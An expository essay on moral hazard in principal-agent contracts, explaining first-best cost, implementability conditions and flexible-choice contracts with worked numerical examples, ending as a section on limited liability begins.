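# Limited liability and risk aversion in principal-agent contracts: when a target distribution over outcomes can be implemented cheaply

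## The contracting problem and the first-best cost

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, who bears the cost of the work and does not fully share her aims. Examples include employers and workers, shareholders and managers, patients and doctors, and clients and lawyers. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) adds newer cases, such as a brand that hires a social media influencer or an AI agent to produce its marketing. When the principal cannot see what the agent does, economists call this moral hazard or hidden action. She can still see the outcome, such as a harvest or a sales figure, and promise pay that depends on it.

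If the agent's effort determined his output with certainty, the principal would lose nothing by not observing it. Laffont and Martimort (2001) point out in *The Theory of Incentives I* that she could infer his effort from his output and pay him as if she had watched. But output usually depends on luck too. A careless tenant farmer may have a good year and a careful one a bad year, so the harvest is only noisy evidence of how the tenant worked. In the now-standard model of Holmstrom (1979), the agent's private action shifts the probabilities of the outcomes.

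A principal who must base the agent's pay on outcomes usually loses nothing by doing so if the agent is risk-neutral and she can take large sums from him after a bad result. She can lose if payments have a floor or if the agent is risk-averse. These two losses have different causes, and we need some definitions to distinguish them.

### Outcomes, distributions and contracts

Let X be the set of possible outcomes. A probability distribution μ over X assigns each outcome x a probability μ(x). Hart and Holmstrom, in *The theory of contracts*, describe three ways to model the agent's choice. In the oldest, the agent chooses an action, which together with chance determines the outcome. A later version attaches a probability distribution to each action. The most abstract version drops the action, and the agent chooses a distribution μ directly at a cost C(μ).

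This last version obscures what the agent physically does, as Hart and Holmstrom concede, but it is very general. It even covers an agent who learns something on the job before he acts. He follows a plan of the form "if I find this, I do that", and any such plan produces some distribution over outcomes. The target distribution is the one the principal wants him to choose.

Models differ in how much choice they give the agent. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) gives him a finite list of actions, each with a distribution over outcomes and a cost. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems* (Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes, 2024) lets him choose any distribution over the possible outcomes, an assumption known as flexible choice. The paper also assumes that the cost function C is convex. This loses no generality because the agent can toss a coin between two distributions, so an even mixture of them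 costs him at most the average of their costs.

A contract w fixes in advance a payment w(x) for each outcome x. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, makes two background assumptions explicit. The outcome is verifiable, so the parties can write an enforceable contract on it, and the principal commits to the contract. Commitment is a stronger assumption than it looks. Once the agent has acted, risk in his pay can no longer affect what he does, so both sides could gain by swapping the risky pay for a sure sum before the outcome arrives. An agent who expected that swap would have no reason to exert effort.

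The order of events is simple. The principal offers a contract, and the agent accepts or refuses it. If he accepts, he privately chooses a distribution, chance draws an outcome from it, and the principal pays what the contract prescribes. Facing a contract w, the agent chooses μ to maximise

Σ μ(x) u(w(x)) − C(μ),

where the sum runs over the outcomes and u is his utility of money, an increasing function with u(0) = 0. The cost C is therefore in units of utility, which will matter as soon as u is anything other than u(w) = w. The principal is risk neutral throughout: she wants the expected value of the outcome, less the expected payment Σ μ(x) w(x), to be as large as possible.

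She also knows u and C, so she can work out what the agent will do under any contract she offers. Hart and Holmstrom stress that she is not trying to find out what he did. She cannot make his pay depend directly on his choice, so she has to lead him to the choice she wants by setting payments on outcomes.

### What a contract has to satisfy

A target μ* is incentive compatible under w if no other distribution gives the agent more:

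Σ μ*(x) u(w(x)) − C(μ*) ≥ Σ μ(x) u(w(x)) − C(μ) for every available μ.

A contract that meets this condition implements μ*. Some targets may have no such contract, depending on what else the agent could do. If the agent is indifferent between the target and something else, the usual convention is that he chooses what the principal prefers. Dütting and colleagues defend this convention by arguing that a tiny change in the payments would make his preference strict.

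He must also be willing to sign. Write U₀ for his outside option, the utility he gets by refusing, for instance by working elsewhere. The participation constraint is

Σ μ*(x) u(w(x)) − C(μ*) ≥ U₀.

Most of the literature does not explain where U₀ comes from. Under perfect competition before signing, it is the utility the agent could get in the market for contracts. Otherwise, as Hart and Holmstrom note, the parties presumably bargain over it, and it can no longer be taken as given.

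Limited liability adds a payment floor, usually w(x) ≥ 0 for every x, so the agent never pays the principal. Laffont and Martimort use a more general floor of −ℓ, where ℓ is the value of the assets the agent can put at stake. An agent with no assets has ℓ = 0, and an agent with unlimited assets has no floor. An agent with a floor of zero may still have wealth. In *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025), the agent starts with some wealth, and the zero floor means only that the contract cannot reduce it.

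If payments cannot fall below zero and some choice costs the agent nothing, he can accept any contract, make that choice, and end up with at least zero. So when his outside option is worth zero, every incentive-compatible contract satisfies the participation constraint.

The agent is risk averse if his utility function u is concave. Each extra unit of money then adds less utility than the one before, so he prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure payment he likes as much as the gamble. If u(w) = √w, an even chance of 0 or 4 gives an expected utility of ½·0 + ½·2 = 1. A sure payment of 1 gives the same utility, so the certainty equivalent is 1. The gamble costs the principal 2 on average. The difference of 1 is the risk premium, which she pays for exposing him to risk.

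Limited liability restricts which payments are allowed, while risk aversion makes the allowed payments worth less to the agent. A risk-neutral agent values the gamble above at its full average of 2, with or without a floor at zero. The floor forbids other gambles, such as one that pays 6 after a good result and takes back 2 after a bad one. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) lists the utility function and the restrictions on payments as separate entries in its notation for a problem.

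Theorists often treat limited liability and risk aversion as substitutes. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, which assumes risk neutrality and limited liability, remarks that limited liability plays the same role as risk aversion does elsewhere, which is to rule out trivial solutions. Either assumption is enough to make the problem interesting, but the costs arise differently. Laffont and Martimort locate the difference in the constraints. The need to give incentives conflicts with the limit on punishment under limited liability, and with the participation constraint under risk aversion, because an agent who has to bear risk wants more pay before he will sign.

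### The first-best cost

How much hidden choice costs the principal depends on what she would pay if she could observe the agent's choice and write it into the contract. She could then promise to pay him only if he chose μ*, so incentive compatibility would drop out and only the participation constraint would remain. She would minimize the expected payment Σ μ*(x) w(x) subject to giving the agent an expected utility of pay of at least C(μ*) + U₀.

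The solution takes two lines. When u is concave, the utility of the average payment is at least as high as the average utility of the payments (Jensen's inequality). So if w satisfies the participation constraint,

u(expected payment) ≥ Σ μ*(x) u(w(x)) ≥ C(μ*) + U₀,

and therefore the expected payment is at least u⁻¹(C(μ*) + U₀), where u⁻¹ is the inverse of u and turns utility back into money. A flat payment of exactly that amount meets the constraint, so the bound is attainable:

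first-best cost of μ* = u⁻¹(C(μ*) + U₀).

For a risk-neutral agent, with u(w) = w, the first-best cost is C(μ*) + U₀. Stole instead derives constant pay from the Borch rule, which requires the ratio of the two parties' marginal utilities of money to be the same in every outcome. A risk-neutral principal has constant marginal utility, so the agent's must be constant too, and if he is risk averse, his pay must therefore be constant.

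With a risk-neutral agent, the inequality from Jensen becomes an equality, so any set of payments with the right average is as good as flat pay. When the agent's choice is hidden, the principal can therefore vary pay across outcomes to give him the right incentives while keeping the same average. If the agent is strictly risk-averse, any such variation raises the expected cost of his pay, but flat pay gives an unobserved agent no reason to choose anything except the distribution that is least costly to him.

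The implementation cost of a target is the lowest expected payment among all permitted contracts that implement it. It can never be lower than the first-best cost, because the contract must satisfy incentive compatibility as well as the participation constraint. Implementation is cheap when the two costs are equal. However, Hart and Holmstrom warn that some simple examples have no optimal contract, so the principal may be able to get as close as she likes to some cost without reaching it. If that limit is the first-best cost, implementation is nearly cheap.

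The payment floor does not appear in the formula for the first-best cost. If the agent's cost and outside option are both at least zero, the flat payment u⁻¹(C(μ*) + U₀) is also at least zero, so a floor at zero permits it. Limited liability can therefore raise the principal's cost only when the agent's choice is hidden, and the same is true of risk aversion.

### Cost first, then target

The principal must decide which distribution to aim for and how to pay for it. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, showed how to make these decisions one at a time. Once the target is fixed, so is the expected value of the outcome, and the contract affects her expected profit only through the expected payment. So she first finds the implementation cost K(μ) of every possible target μ, then chooses the target with the highest expected value net of K(μ).

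They proposed this because the usual method was flawed. Most earlier work had replaced incentive compatibility with the condition that the agent's utility be at a stationary point, where a small change in his action makes no difference to him. The economist James Mirrlees had shown that this is invalid in general, because the agent may prefer a very different action to the one at the stationary point.

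Grossman and Hart kept the full constraint and showed that, if the agent's attitude to gambles over income does not depend on his action, finding the cheapest contract is a convex programme, which can be solved reliably. Their method treats the principal as choosing the utility v(x) = u(w(x)) that the agent gets from his pay in each outcome, instead of the payment itself. The incentive compatibility and participation constraints are then linear in v(x), and the expected payment, Σ μ(x) u⁻¹(v(x)), is convex in v(x). If the agent is risk neutral and has finitely many actions, the expected payment is also linear, and the principal solves one linear programme for each action.

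An example from Dütting and colleagues illustrates the method. A risk-neutral agent has three actions, and the possible outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal. Action 1 costs the agent nothing and always yields 0. Action 2 costs 1 and yields 1 or 7 with equal probability. Action 3 costs 2 and yields 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. Payments cannot be negative, and the agent's outside option is zero.

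| Action | First-best cost | Expected value to the principal | Implementation cost | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

For action 2, the principal can pay 1 after either of the valuable outcomes and nothing after the worthless one. The agent then breaks even, and he would be worse off taking action 3. For action 3, the cheapest contract pays 3 after the outcome worth 7 and nothing otherwise, an expected payment of 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. Action 2 is therefore cheap to implement, but action 3 requires an extra 0.5. This is a rent, utility above the agent's outside option that the principal must leave him because of the floor on payments. She still chooses to implement action 3 because its higher expected value more than covers the higher expected payment.

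The literature studies K(μ) itself. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, considers a principal who pays an expert to gather information, and defines her indirect cost of information as the least she must spend to have him learn a given thing. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* sets the cost to infinity when no contract implements the target, so the principal never chooses an impossible target.

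Choosing the target is usually harder than finding the least costly contract that implements it. Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, notes that the choice of target is a convex problem only under stringent conditions, although a line search, which tries one action after another, solves it when the action is a single number. He adds that most of the economic insight comes from the cost problem.

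### A project that succeeds or fails

The simplest case of flexible choice has two outcomes, and Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes use it to introduce their model. Suppose a project either succeeds or fails. The agent can choose any probability of success p from 0 to 1, at a cost to himself of 5p². Success is worth 6 to the principal, and failure is worth 0. The agent's outside option is also worth 0.

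The target is p = 0.6, which costs the agent 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. His marginal cost there, the rate at which his cost rises as probability moves from failure to success, is 10p = 6, so raising the chance of success from 60 to 61 per cent would cost him about 0.06 more.

The marginal cost and the value of success are both 6 because the target, p = 0.6, maximizes total surplus. With a risk-neutral agent, that surplus is 6p − 5p², which is largest where 10p = 6. The principal would therefore pick this target if she could watch the agent. The project would then bring in 3.6 on average, and she would pay the first-best cost of 1.8 and keep the other 1.8.

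If the agent instead has the utility function u(w) = √w and nothing else changes, producing the target still lowers his utility by 1.8 units. A flat payment w that compensates him must satisfy √w = 1.8, so the first-best cost is 1.8² = 3.24 and the principal keeps only 0.36. She would prefer a lower p with this agent even if she could observe his choice, but holding the target at 0.6 makes the costs easier to follow.

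The first-best costs of 1.8 and 3.24 differ only because of the rate at which this agent turns money into utility. The difference is not compensation for risk, since the agent's choice is not hidden in the first-best case and flat pay carries no risk. The cost of hidden choice is whatever the principal pays above 1.8 in the first case and above 3.24 in the second.

When she cannot observe p, she has two numbers to set, a payment w_S after success and a payment w_F after failure. The agent then chooses p to maximise

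p u(w_S) + (1 − p) u(w_F) − 5p².

If the two payments are equal, p affects only the agent's cost, so he chooses p = 0. With a flat payment of 1.8 or 3.24, the project is therefore certain to fail. To get p = 0.6, the principal has to pay more after success than after failure, which she can do by raising w_S or lowering w_F. Limited liability stops her from lowering w_F below zero. The same limit applies to the agent with square-root utility, because √w is undefined for negative w. He also values risky pay at less than its expected value, and the gap between the payments makes his pay risky.

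## Which distributions can be implemented at all

Some target distributions cannot be implemented, however much the principal is willing to pay. Payments depend only on outcomes, so if the agent has a less costly way to produce the same distribution over outcomes, he will prefer it under any contract. This is the only obstacle when he chooses from a finite list of actions. If he can instead choose any distribution, the obstacle almost disappears, but the principal then has hardly any freedom in structuring his pay.

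### A fixed list of actions

Suppose an agent can make a project succeed with probability 0, 0.5 or 1, through effort that lowers his utility by 0, 3 or 4 units. The principal wants the middle action. Let the bonus b be the agent's utility from the payment after success minus his utility from the payment after failure. He prefers the middle action to the lowest one if 0.5b − 3 ≥ 0, which requires a bonus of at least 6. He prefers it to the highest one if 0.5b − 3 ≥ b − 4, which requires a bonus of at most 2. No bonus meets both conditions, so the principal cannot implement the middle action.

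The middle action costs 3 and succeeds half the time. The agent could get the same chance of success at an average cost of 2 by tossing a coin and taking the lowest action on heads and the highest on tails. If the middle action cost 1, it would cost less than the coin toss, and any bonus from 2 to 6 would implement it.

This test is fully general. Hermalin and Katz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*, showed that an action is implementable exactly when no mixture of the other actions gives the same distribution over outcomes at a lower average cost. I.e., there must be no weights λ₁, λ₂, …, all at least zero and adding up to one, for which

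Σ λₖ μₖ(x) = μ*(x) for every outcome x, and Σ λₖ cₖ < c*,

where μ* and c* are the distribution and cost of the target action, μₖ and cₖ are those of another action k, and the sums run over the other actions.

Such a mixture rules the target out because, under any contract, it gives the agent the same chances of each payment as the target does and costs him less. This holds even if he cannot randomize. His payoff from a mixture is the average of his payoffs from the actions in it, so if the mixture gives him a higher payoff than the target, at least one of those actions does too.

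Conversely, if there is no cheaper mixture, a suitable contract always exists. Sekiguchi (2001), in *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models*, calls this the surprising part of the theorem. The failed example suggests why it holds. Adding its two inequalities gives b − 6 ≥ b − 4, where the bonus cancels and leaves a false statement about costs. The proof shows that whenever no contract works, the constraints contradict each other in this way.

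In terms of v(x), the agent's utility from the payment after outcome x, he prefers the target to action k if

Σ v(x) [μ*(x) − μₖ(x)] ≥ c* − cₖ,

where the sum now runs over outcomes. There is one such inequality for each alternative action. As they are all linear in v(x), finding a contract amounts to solving a linear programme with nothing to minimise, where any solution will do.

Every linear programme has a dual, which assigns a weight of at least zero to each inequality. Here the dual problem is to choose weights λₖ that maximise Σ λₖ(c* − cₖ), on the condition that every v(x) cancels when we multiply each inequality by its weight and add them up. Setting every weight to zero meets this condition, so the dual is always feasible. By the duality theorem, either a contract exists or the dual's value can grow without limit.

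If the value of the dual can grow without limit, some set of weights gives a positive value. Dividing these weights by their total makes them add up to one, so they describe a mixture. This mixture has exactly the target's distribution because every v(x) cancels, and it costs less than the target because the value is positive. Conversely, if a lower-cost mixture with the target's distribution exists, multiplying its weights by any positive number multiplies the dual's value by the same number, so the value has no limit and no contract exists.

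A payment floor at zero does not change this result. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) proves it for payments that cannot be negative. In that case the dual requires only that the mixture give each outcome at least as much probability as the target does, but since both sets of probabilities sum to one, they must be equal. The result also follows more directly from the fact that adding the same amount to every v(x) does not change how the agent ranks his actions. The principal can therefore take any contract that implements the target and raise every v(x) equally until the contract meets the floor and the participation constraint.

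Risk aversion makes no difference either, because the argument depends only on the utilities v(x), not on the money needed to produce them. It assumes, however, that enough money can produce any utility. If the agent's utility from pay could never exceed 1 and his pay could never fall below zero, no contract could give him a bonus of 2 in utility, and the principal could not implement the middle action in the successful example. With that exception, limited liability and risk aversion affect how much a target costs the principal, not whether the principal can implement it.

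### What the mixture condition rules out

The condition is most restrictive when there are few outcomes and many actions. With two outcomes, every success probability between the lowest and the highest is a mixture of those two, so whether an action between them is implementable depends on costs. With more outcomes, it is harder for a mixture to match the target exactly. Hermalin and Katz therefore also gave a simpler test that ignores costs. An action is implementable if its distribution is not a mixture of the other actions' distributions. Sekiguchi points out that an action passes this test if it makes some outcome more likely, or less likely, than every other action does. The certain success in the first example passes, so it is implementable at a cost of 4 and would still be at a cost of 400.

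If the agent is risk-neutral, the principal can implement the first-best action, which is the one she would choose if she could observe the agent. This is because no mixture of actions can produce the same distribution over outcomes at a lower cost. Such a mixture would give a higher total surplus than the first-best action, so at least one action in it would too, but the first-best action maximizes total surplus.

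With a risk-averse agent the argument no longer holds. Let u(w) = √w, let success be worth 16, and let the costs of the three actions be 0, 2.1 and 4. If the principal observes the action, she pays the square of its cost. The middle action then earns her 8 − 4.41 = 3.59, and the other two earn her nothing. But she cannot implement the middle action when it is hidden, because the coin toss costs the agent only 2. Sekiguchi shows that a first-best action can be impossible to implement only if it would stop being first-best once the principal could order the agent to randomise. In the example she would order the coin toss, pay a flat 4 for it, and keep 4.

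Implementability is particularly important in one of Hermalin and Katz's models, where the principal sees what the agent did but cannot prove it in court, and the two can renegotiate before the outcome arrives. In the version with costs of 0, 1 and 4, again with u(w) = √w, a contract that pays 4 after success and nothing after failure gives the agent a bonus of 2 units of utility, just enough to implement the middle action. Once the principal has seen him take that action, she offers a sure payment of 1, the first-best cost, in place of the gamble. He accepts because 1 is the gamble's certainty equivalent. If he had taken the lowest action, the contract would have been worthless and she would have offered nothing, so the prospect of renegotiation does not change his incentives.

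Sekiguchi reports that, in this setting, every implementable action can be implemented at its first-best cost. The swap works because the principal's offer depends on what she saw. The result also assumes that her offer is take-it-or-leave-it. Hermalin and Katz tried to extend it to cases where the two sides share the bargaining power, but Edlin and Hermalin (2001), in *Implementing the First Best in an Agency Relationship with Renegotiation*, found that the proof was wrong and gave a correct one under a slightly stronger assumption. They warn that if outcomes reveal little about the action, the initial contract may need a very wide gap between payments, and the lower payment may be negative.

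The only known way around the mixture condition is for the principal to announce several payment rules without saying which will apply. *Ambiguous Contracts* studies this case for an agent who judges each action by the rule under which that action is worst for him. If he cannot randomise, the principal can implement any action unless a single lower-cost action has exactly the same distribution. If he can randomise, *Ambiguous Contracts* shows that ambiguity gives the principal no advantage, because a mixture of actions hedges against the rules and can be better for him than every action in it.

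### From actions to distributions

In the first example, with costs of 0, 3 and 4, the principal can implement an even chance of success but not the middle action. With a bonus of 4, the agent gets 0 from the lowest action, −1 from the middle one and 0 from the highest, so tossing a coin between the lowest and the highest is among his best options. The coin toss costs him 2 on average, compared with 3 for the middle action.

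Under flexible choice, the cost function is convex because it already accounts for the agent's option to randomize. No mixture of other distributions that produces the target can therefore cost him less than choosing the target directly, so every distribution passes Hermalin and Katz's test. Passing the test is almost enough to make a distribution implementable, but the agent now has infinitely many alternatives, and deterring him from all of them may require infinite payments.

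Georgiadis and colleagues rule this out with an assumption about the agent's costs. The outcomes in their model are output levels from a set with a minimum and a maximum. The agent's utility of money is continuous, strictly increasing and without an upper limit. They assume that C is convex and continuous, and make two further assumptions about it.

The first is monotonicity, which means that a distribution costs the agent at least as much as any distribution it first-order stochastically dominates. One distribution dominates another in this sense if, for every level of output, it is at least as likely to exceed that level. Monotonicity holds, for instance, if the agent can secretly throw output away, since he can then produce any dominated distribution by producing the better one and discarding some of the output.

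The second is smoothness. For every distribution μ there must be a continuous function c_μ(x) such that, for every other distribution μ′,

[C(μ + ε(μ′ − μ)) − C(μ)] / ε → Σ c_μ(x) [μ′(x) − μ(x)] as ε shrinks to zero.

(With a continuum of outputs, the sum becomes an integral.) The left side is the rate at which the agent's cost rises as he moves a small fraction ε of the way from μ to μ′. The right side builds up the same rate outcome by outcome. The function c_μ(x), called the Gateaux derivative of C, is the marginal cost of outcome x. Adding a constant to c_μ doesn't change the sum, because the changes in probability add up to zero, so we can set c_μ to zero at the lowest output. Then c_μ(x) is the rate at which the agent's cost rises as he moves probability from the lowest output to x, like the marginal cost of 10p in the project that succeeds or fails.

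### One condition for each outcome

Now take a target μ* and a contract w, and suppose the agent considers a small change. He moves a little probability ε from an outcome x, which the target produces, to some other outcome y. His expected utility from pay changes by ε[u(w(y)) − u(w(x))], and his cost rises by about ε[c_μ*(y) − c_μ*(x)]. If the target is his best choice, no such change can benefit him, so

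u(w(y)) − c_μ*(y) ≤ u(w(x)) − c_μ*(x).

If the target produces y as well, he could also move probability the other way, and the same inequality must hold in reverse. The difference between utility from pay and marginal cost must therefore be the same for all outcomes that the target produces. Calling this common value m, we get

u(w(x)) = c_μ*(x) + m for every x in the support of μ*,

and u(w(x)) ≤ c_μ*(x) + m for every other x.

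The support is the set of outcomes that the target can produce. (With a continuum of outputs, the equation may fail on a set of outputs that has probability zero.)

Under a contract that meets the condition, the agent cannot gain from large changes either. His cost function is convex and so never falls below its tangent, which means that moving from μ* to any other distribution μ raises his cost by at least Σ c_μ*(x)[μ(x) − μ*(x)]. His expected utility from pay rises by at most the same amount. Mirrlees's objection to the first-order approach does not apply here, because the agent's payoff is concave in the distribution he chooses.

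It follows that every distribution is implementable. The principal works out the marginal cost of each outcome at the target, adds a constant large enough to respect the payment floor, and pays the sum of money that yields this utility:

w(x) = u⁻¹(c_μ*(x) + m).

Such a sum always exists, because marginal cost is bounded and enough money can give the agent any level of utility. But the principal must be free to pay it. If she cannot pay the agent more than the project earns, some target distributions cannot be implemented.

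The same condition implies that all contracts that implement the target give the agent the same differences in utility between the outcomes the target produces, so only m is left to choose. Georgiadis and colleagues note that finding the least costly contract is then trivial. The principal picks the lowest m that the payment floor allows or, if the agent is wealthy enough that the floor doesn't bind, the m at which he is just willing to sign.

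By contrast, when the agent chose from a fixed list, any bonus from 2 to 6 could implement the middle action, which had a cost of 1. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* shows that if a risk-neutral agent has n actions and payments cannot be negative, some least-cost contract rewards at most n − 1 outcomes, however many outcomes there are. With three actions, the contract never needs more than two positive payments, even if output can take a hundred values. If the agent can instead choose any distribution over those hundred values, the contract needs the right payment for every value in the target's support.

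### An example with three outcomes

Suppose output x can be low, middle or high, with c(x) = 0, 1 and 3 respectively. The agent chooses a distribution over these levels at cost K(a) = a², where a is the average of c(x) under that distribution. Georgiadis and colleagues use this type of cost, an increasing, convex function of such an average, as an example throughout their paper. By the chain rule, the marginal cost of an outcome is K′(a)c(x), which here is 2a·c(x).

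Let the target be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Then a = 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.9, the agent's cost is 0.81, and K′(a) = 1.8. The contract must give the agent the following utilities from pay.

| Output | Target probability | c(x) | Marginal cost | Utility from pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | m |
| Middle | 0.3 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 + m |
| High | 0.2 | 3 | 5.4 | 5.4 + m |

We can check this with a small change. If the agent moves a probability of 0.01 from low to high output, his expected utility from pay rises by 0.054. The average a rises from 0.9 to 0.93, so his cost rises from 0.81 to 0.8649, or by 0.0549, and he is worse off by 0.0009. Larger changes don't help him either, because any distribution with average a gives him 1.8a + m − a², which is largest at a = 0.9.

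If the agent is risk neutral, the payments differ by the same amounts as the utilities. If u(w) = √w, each payment is the square of the corresponding utility, so the payments are 0, 3.24 and 29.16 when m = 0, and 1, 7.84 and 40.96 when m = 1. The condition fixes differences in utility, so the gaps between this agent's payments widen as m rises.

Small errors in the contract can have large effects. Suppose the principal raises the agent's utility for high output from 5.4 to 6 and keeps m = 0. High output now gives the agent 2 units of utility per unit of c(x), while middle output gives him 1.8, so he stops producing middle output. He maximises 2a − a², which gives a = 1, and chooses low output with probability 2/3 and high output with probability 1/3.

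The right contract makes the target one of the agent's best choices but not the only one, because (0.7, 0, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9, 0) also have an average of 0.9 and leave him just as well off. Every contract that implements the target has the same shape, so no change in payments can make him strictly prefer the target. The defence that Dütting and colleagues offer for the usual convention about ties therefore fails here, and the principal depends on the agent's goodwill. If the agent's cost were strictly convex in the distribution itself, and not just in a, the target would be his only best choice.

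It is flexible choice that pins down the payments, and neither the target nor its cost would do so alone. Imagine an agent who can choose only his effort e, between 0 and 1, and whose effort leads to the distribution (1 − e, 0.6e, 0.4e). Let each distribution cost him what it did before, so that effort e costs (1.8e)² = 3.24e². The target (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is now an effort of 0.5. To implement it, the principal needs only that the marginal benefit of effort equal its marginal cost. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are his utilities from pay after low, middle and high output, this means

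0.6v₂ + 0.4v₃ − v₁ = 3.24.

The utilities (0, 1.8, 5.4) satisfy this equation, but so do (0, 5.4, 0) and (0, 0, 8.1). The principal can therefore get the same effort by rewarding only middle output or only high output. If the contract rewarded only middle output, the flexible agent would produce middle output for certain. If it rewarded only high output, the flexible agent would choose high output with probability 0.45 and low output otherwise.

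When many contracts implement the same target, the principal can choose among them as in the classic theory, by basing pay on how strongly each outcome indicates that the agent did what she wanted. She has no such choice when the agent is flexible. Georgiadis and colleagues regard the main lesson of their paper as being that the contract reimburses the agent for the marginal cost of each outcome, and that how informative the outcome is plays almost no part. The exception is an outcome that the target never produces. Such an outcome proves that the agent chose something else, and his pay after it must be low enough not to tempt him.

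Versions of the condition appeared earlier for particular cost functions. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) derived one for finitely many outcomes, an agent whose attitude to risk does not depend on his wealth, and effort costs measured in money. They showed that the contracts implementing a given distribution differ only in the certainty equivalent they give the agent. Diamond (1998) let the cost depend only on average output, much as in the example above. Mattsson and Weibull (2022) used a cost that grows with the statistical distance between the agent's distribution and a default one. Georgiadis and colleagues present their contribution as extending the condition to any smooth cost. Given this generality, informativeness must be irrelevant because the agent is flexible, not because the cost function has a particular form.

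### Why pay rises with output

In the three-outcome example, the agent's pay rises with output. Under monotone costs this is true of every target, and the argument does not require smoothness. Suppose a contract paid more after some low output than after a higher one that the target sometimes produces. The agent could shift probability from the higher output to the lower one. This would raise his expected pay without raising his cost, since the old distribution dominates the new one, so the target would not be his best choice.

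This argument covers only outputs that the target produces. Take the target (0.1, 0.9, 0) from the example, where again a = 0.9. The utility from pay after high output can be anything up to 5.4 + m, including zero, because high output never occurs. But Georgiadis and colleagues show that the principal can always replace the pay for each output with the highest pay for any output up to that level. Under the new contract, pay never falls as output rises, and the principal implements the same target at the same cost.

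When the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, requiring that pay never fall as output rises can increase the expected payment needed to implement an action. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* gives an example with six outcomes in which the optimal payments, from the worst outcome to the best, are about 0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 2.04 and 0. The expected payment is 2.04, and any contract that meets the requirement and implements the same action has a higher expected payment.

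Some actions cannot be implemented with pay that never falls as the outcome improves. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* shows that an action can be implemented this way exactly when no mixture of other actions *dominates* its distribution at a lower cost. This condition is stricter than Hermalin and Katz's, which excludes only lower-cost mixtures with the *same* distribution. For example, suppose the agent can guarantee success at no cost. The principal can then get him to choose an even chance of success at a cost of 1 only by paying him more for failure than for success. Such cases cannot arise under flexible choice with convex, monotone costs, because every mixture that dominates the target then costs at least as much as the target.

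The monotonicity assumption matters because, as Georgiadis and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper, two common cost functions lack it. One is quadratic in the probabilities. The other is relative entropy, which measures how far the agent's distribution is from a default, so any departure from the default is costly, even one toward a worse distribution. Under relative entropy, the marginal cost of an outcome is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of its target probability to its default probability. If the default gives each of three outputs a probability of 1/3 and the target is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the agent must get the highest pay for middle output. The outcome-by-outcome condition still holds, but the payments it prescribes no longer rise with output.

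### Without smoothness

If we drop smoothness, two things can go wrong, and only one of them matters for whether a target is implementable.

The cost function may have a kink. Suppose the agent can choose success probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 at costs of 0, 1 and 4, and can also randomize among them. Raising the probability of success then costs him 2 per unit up to 0.5 and 6 per unit after that. A kink gives the principal more contracts to choose from. In this example, any bonus from 2 to 6 implements an even chance of success.

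The slope of the agent's cost may also become infinite. Suppose he chooses a success probability p at a cost of 1 − √(1 − p). Certain success costs him only 1, but his marginal cost is 1/(2√(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. He chooses p = 0.99 if the bonus for success is 5, and p = 0.9999 if it is 50. No finite bonus makes him choose p = 1, because his marginal cost exceeds the bonus when p is close enough to 1.

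Here the principal cannot implement certain success but can get as close to it as she likes. Georgiadis and colleagues prove more generally that the implementable distributions are dense, meaning that one lies arbitrarily close to any target, even if costs are neither smooth nor monotone. Their proof uses Brøndsted and Rockafellar's theorem that a convex function has a supporting line of finite slope at points arbitrarily close to any given point. Wherever the cost function has such a line, the line's slopes give the utility differences that the contract needs. With finitely many outcomes, a convex cost function is smooth at almost every distribution.

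However, the theorem does not give the cost of implementing these nearby targets. In the example, the bonus of 50 after success is far more than the agent's total cost of about 1. If the principal cannot pay the agent less than zero after failure, she would have to pay nearly all of that bonus.

### How much flexibility the result needs

Real agents cannot choose freely among all distributions. Georgiadis and colleagues call their model stylised and accept that many distributions may be infeasible, even some that are worse than feasible ones. An infeasible distribution in effect has an infinite cost, so monotonicity can fail too. The earlier version of their paper cites evidence that agents have at least some control over the shape of the distribution. Fund managers change the riskiness of their portfolios to suit their incentives, and salespeople shift sales between pay periods.

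The result requires only *local* flexibility, meaning that the agent can move at least a small step from the target towards any other distribution, even if he cannot reach it. Suppose the agent with cost 5p² can choose only success probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8. At a target of 0.6 he can still move in both directions, so the bonus must equal his marginal cost of 6. At a target of 0.8 he can only move down, so any bonus of 8 or more implements the target and the contract is no longer unique.

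Some cases without local flexibility are easy to fix. If events beyond the agent's control guarantee each outcome a minimum probability, he cannot push an outcome below it. Georgiadis and colleagues suggest treating him as choosing how to distribute the remaining probability, which he fully controls. The condition then applies to that choice.

No such repair exists when the agent chooses a single level of effort, as in most versions of Holmstrom's 1979 model. Any change in effort alters the probabilities of many outcomes at once, as it did for the agent with the distribution (1 − e, 0.6e, 0.4e). The principal then faces one condition on average pay instead of one for each outcome. She may be unable to implement some targets, but she may have many contracts that implement the others, and some may be much cheaper than the rest.

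## Limited liability and the rent it creates

Lowering every payment by the same sum does not change how a risk-neutral agent ranks his choices. The principal can take any contract that implements the target and lower its payments equally until the agent is just willing to sign. His expected pay is then C(μ*) + U₀, the first-best cost. So if the agent can pay whatever sum the contract demands, every implementable target is cheap.

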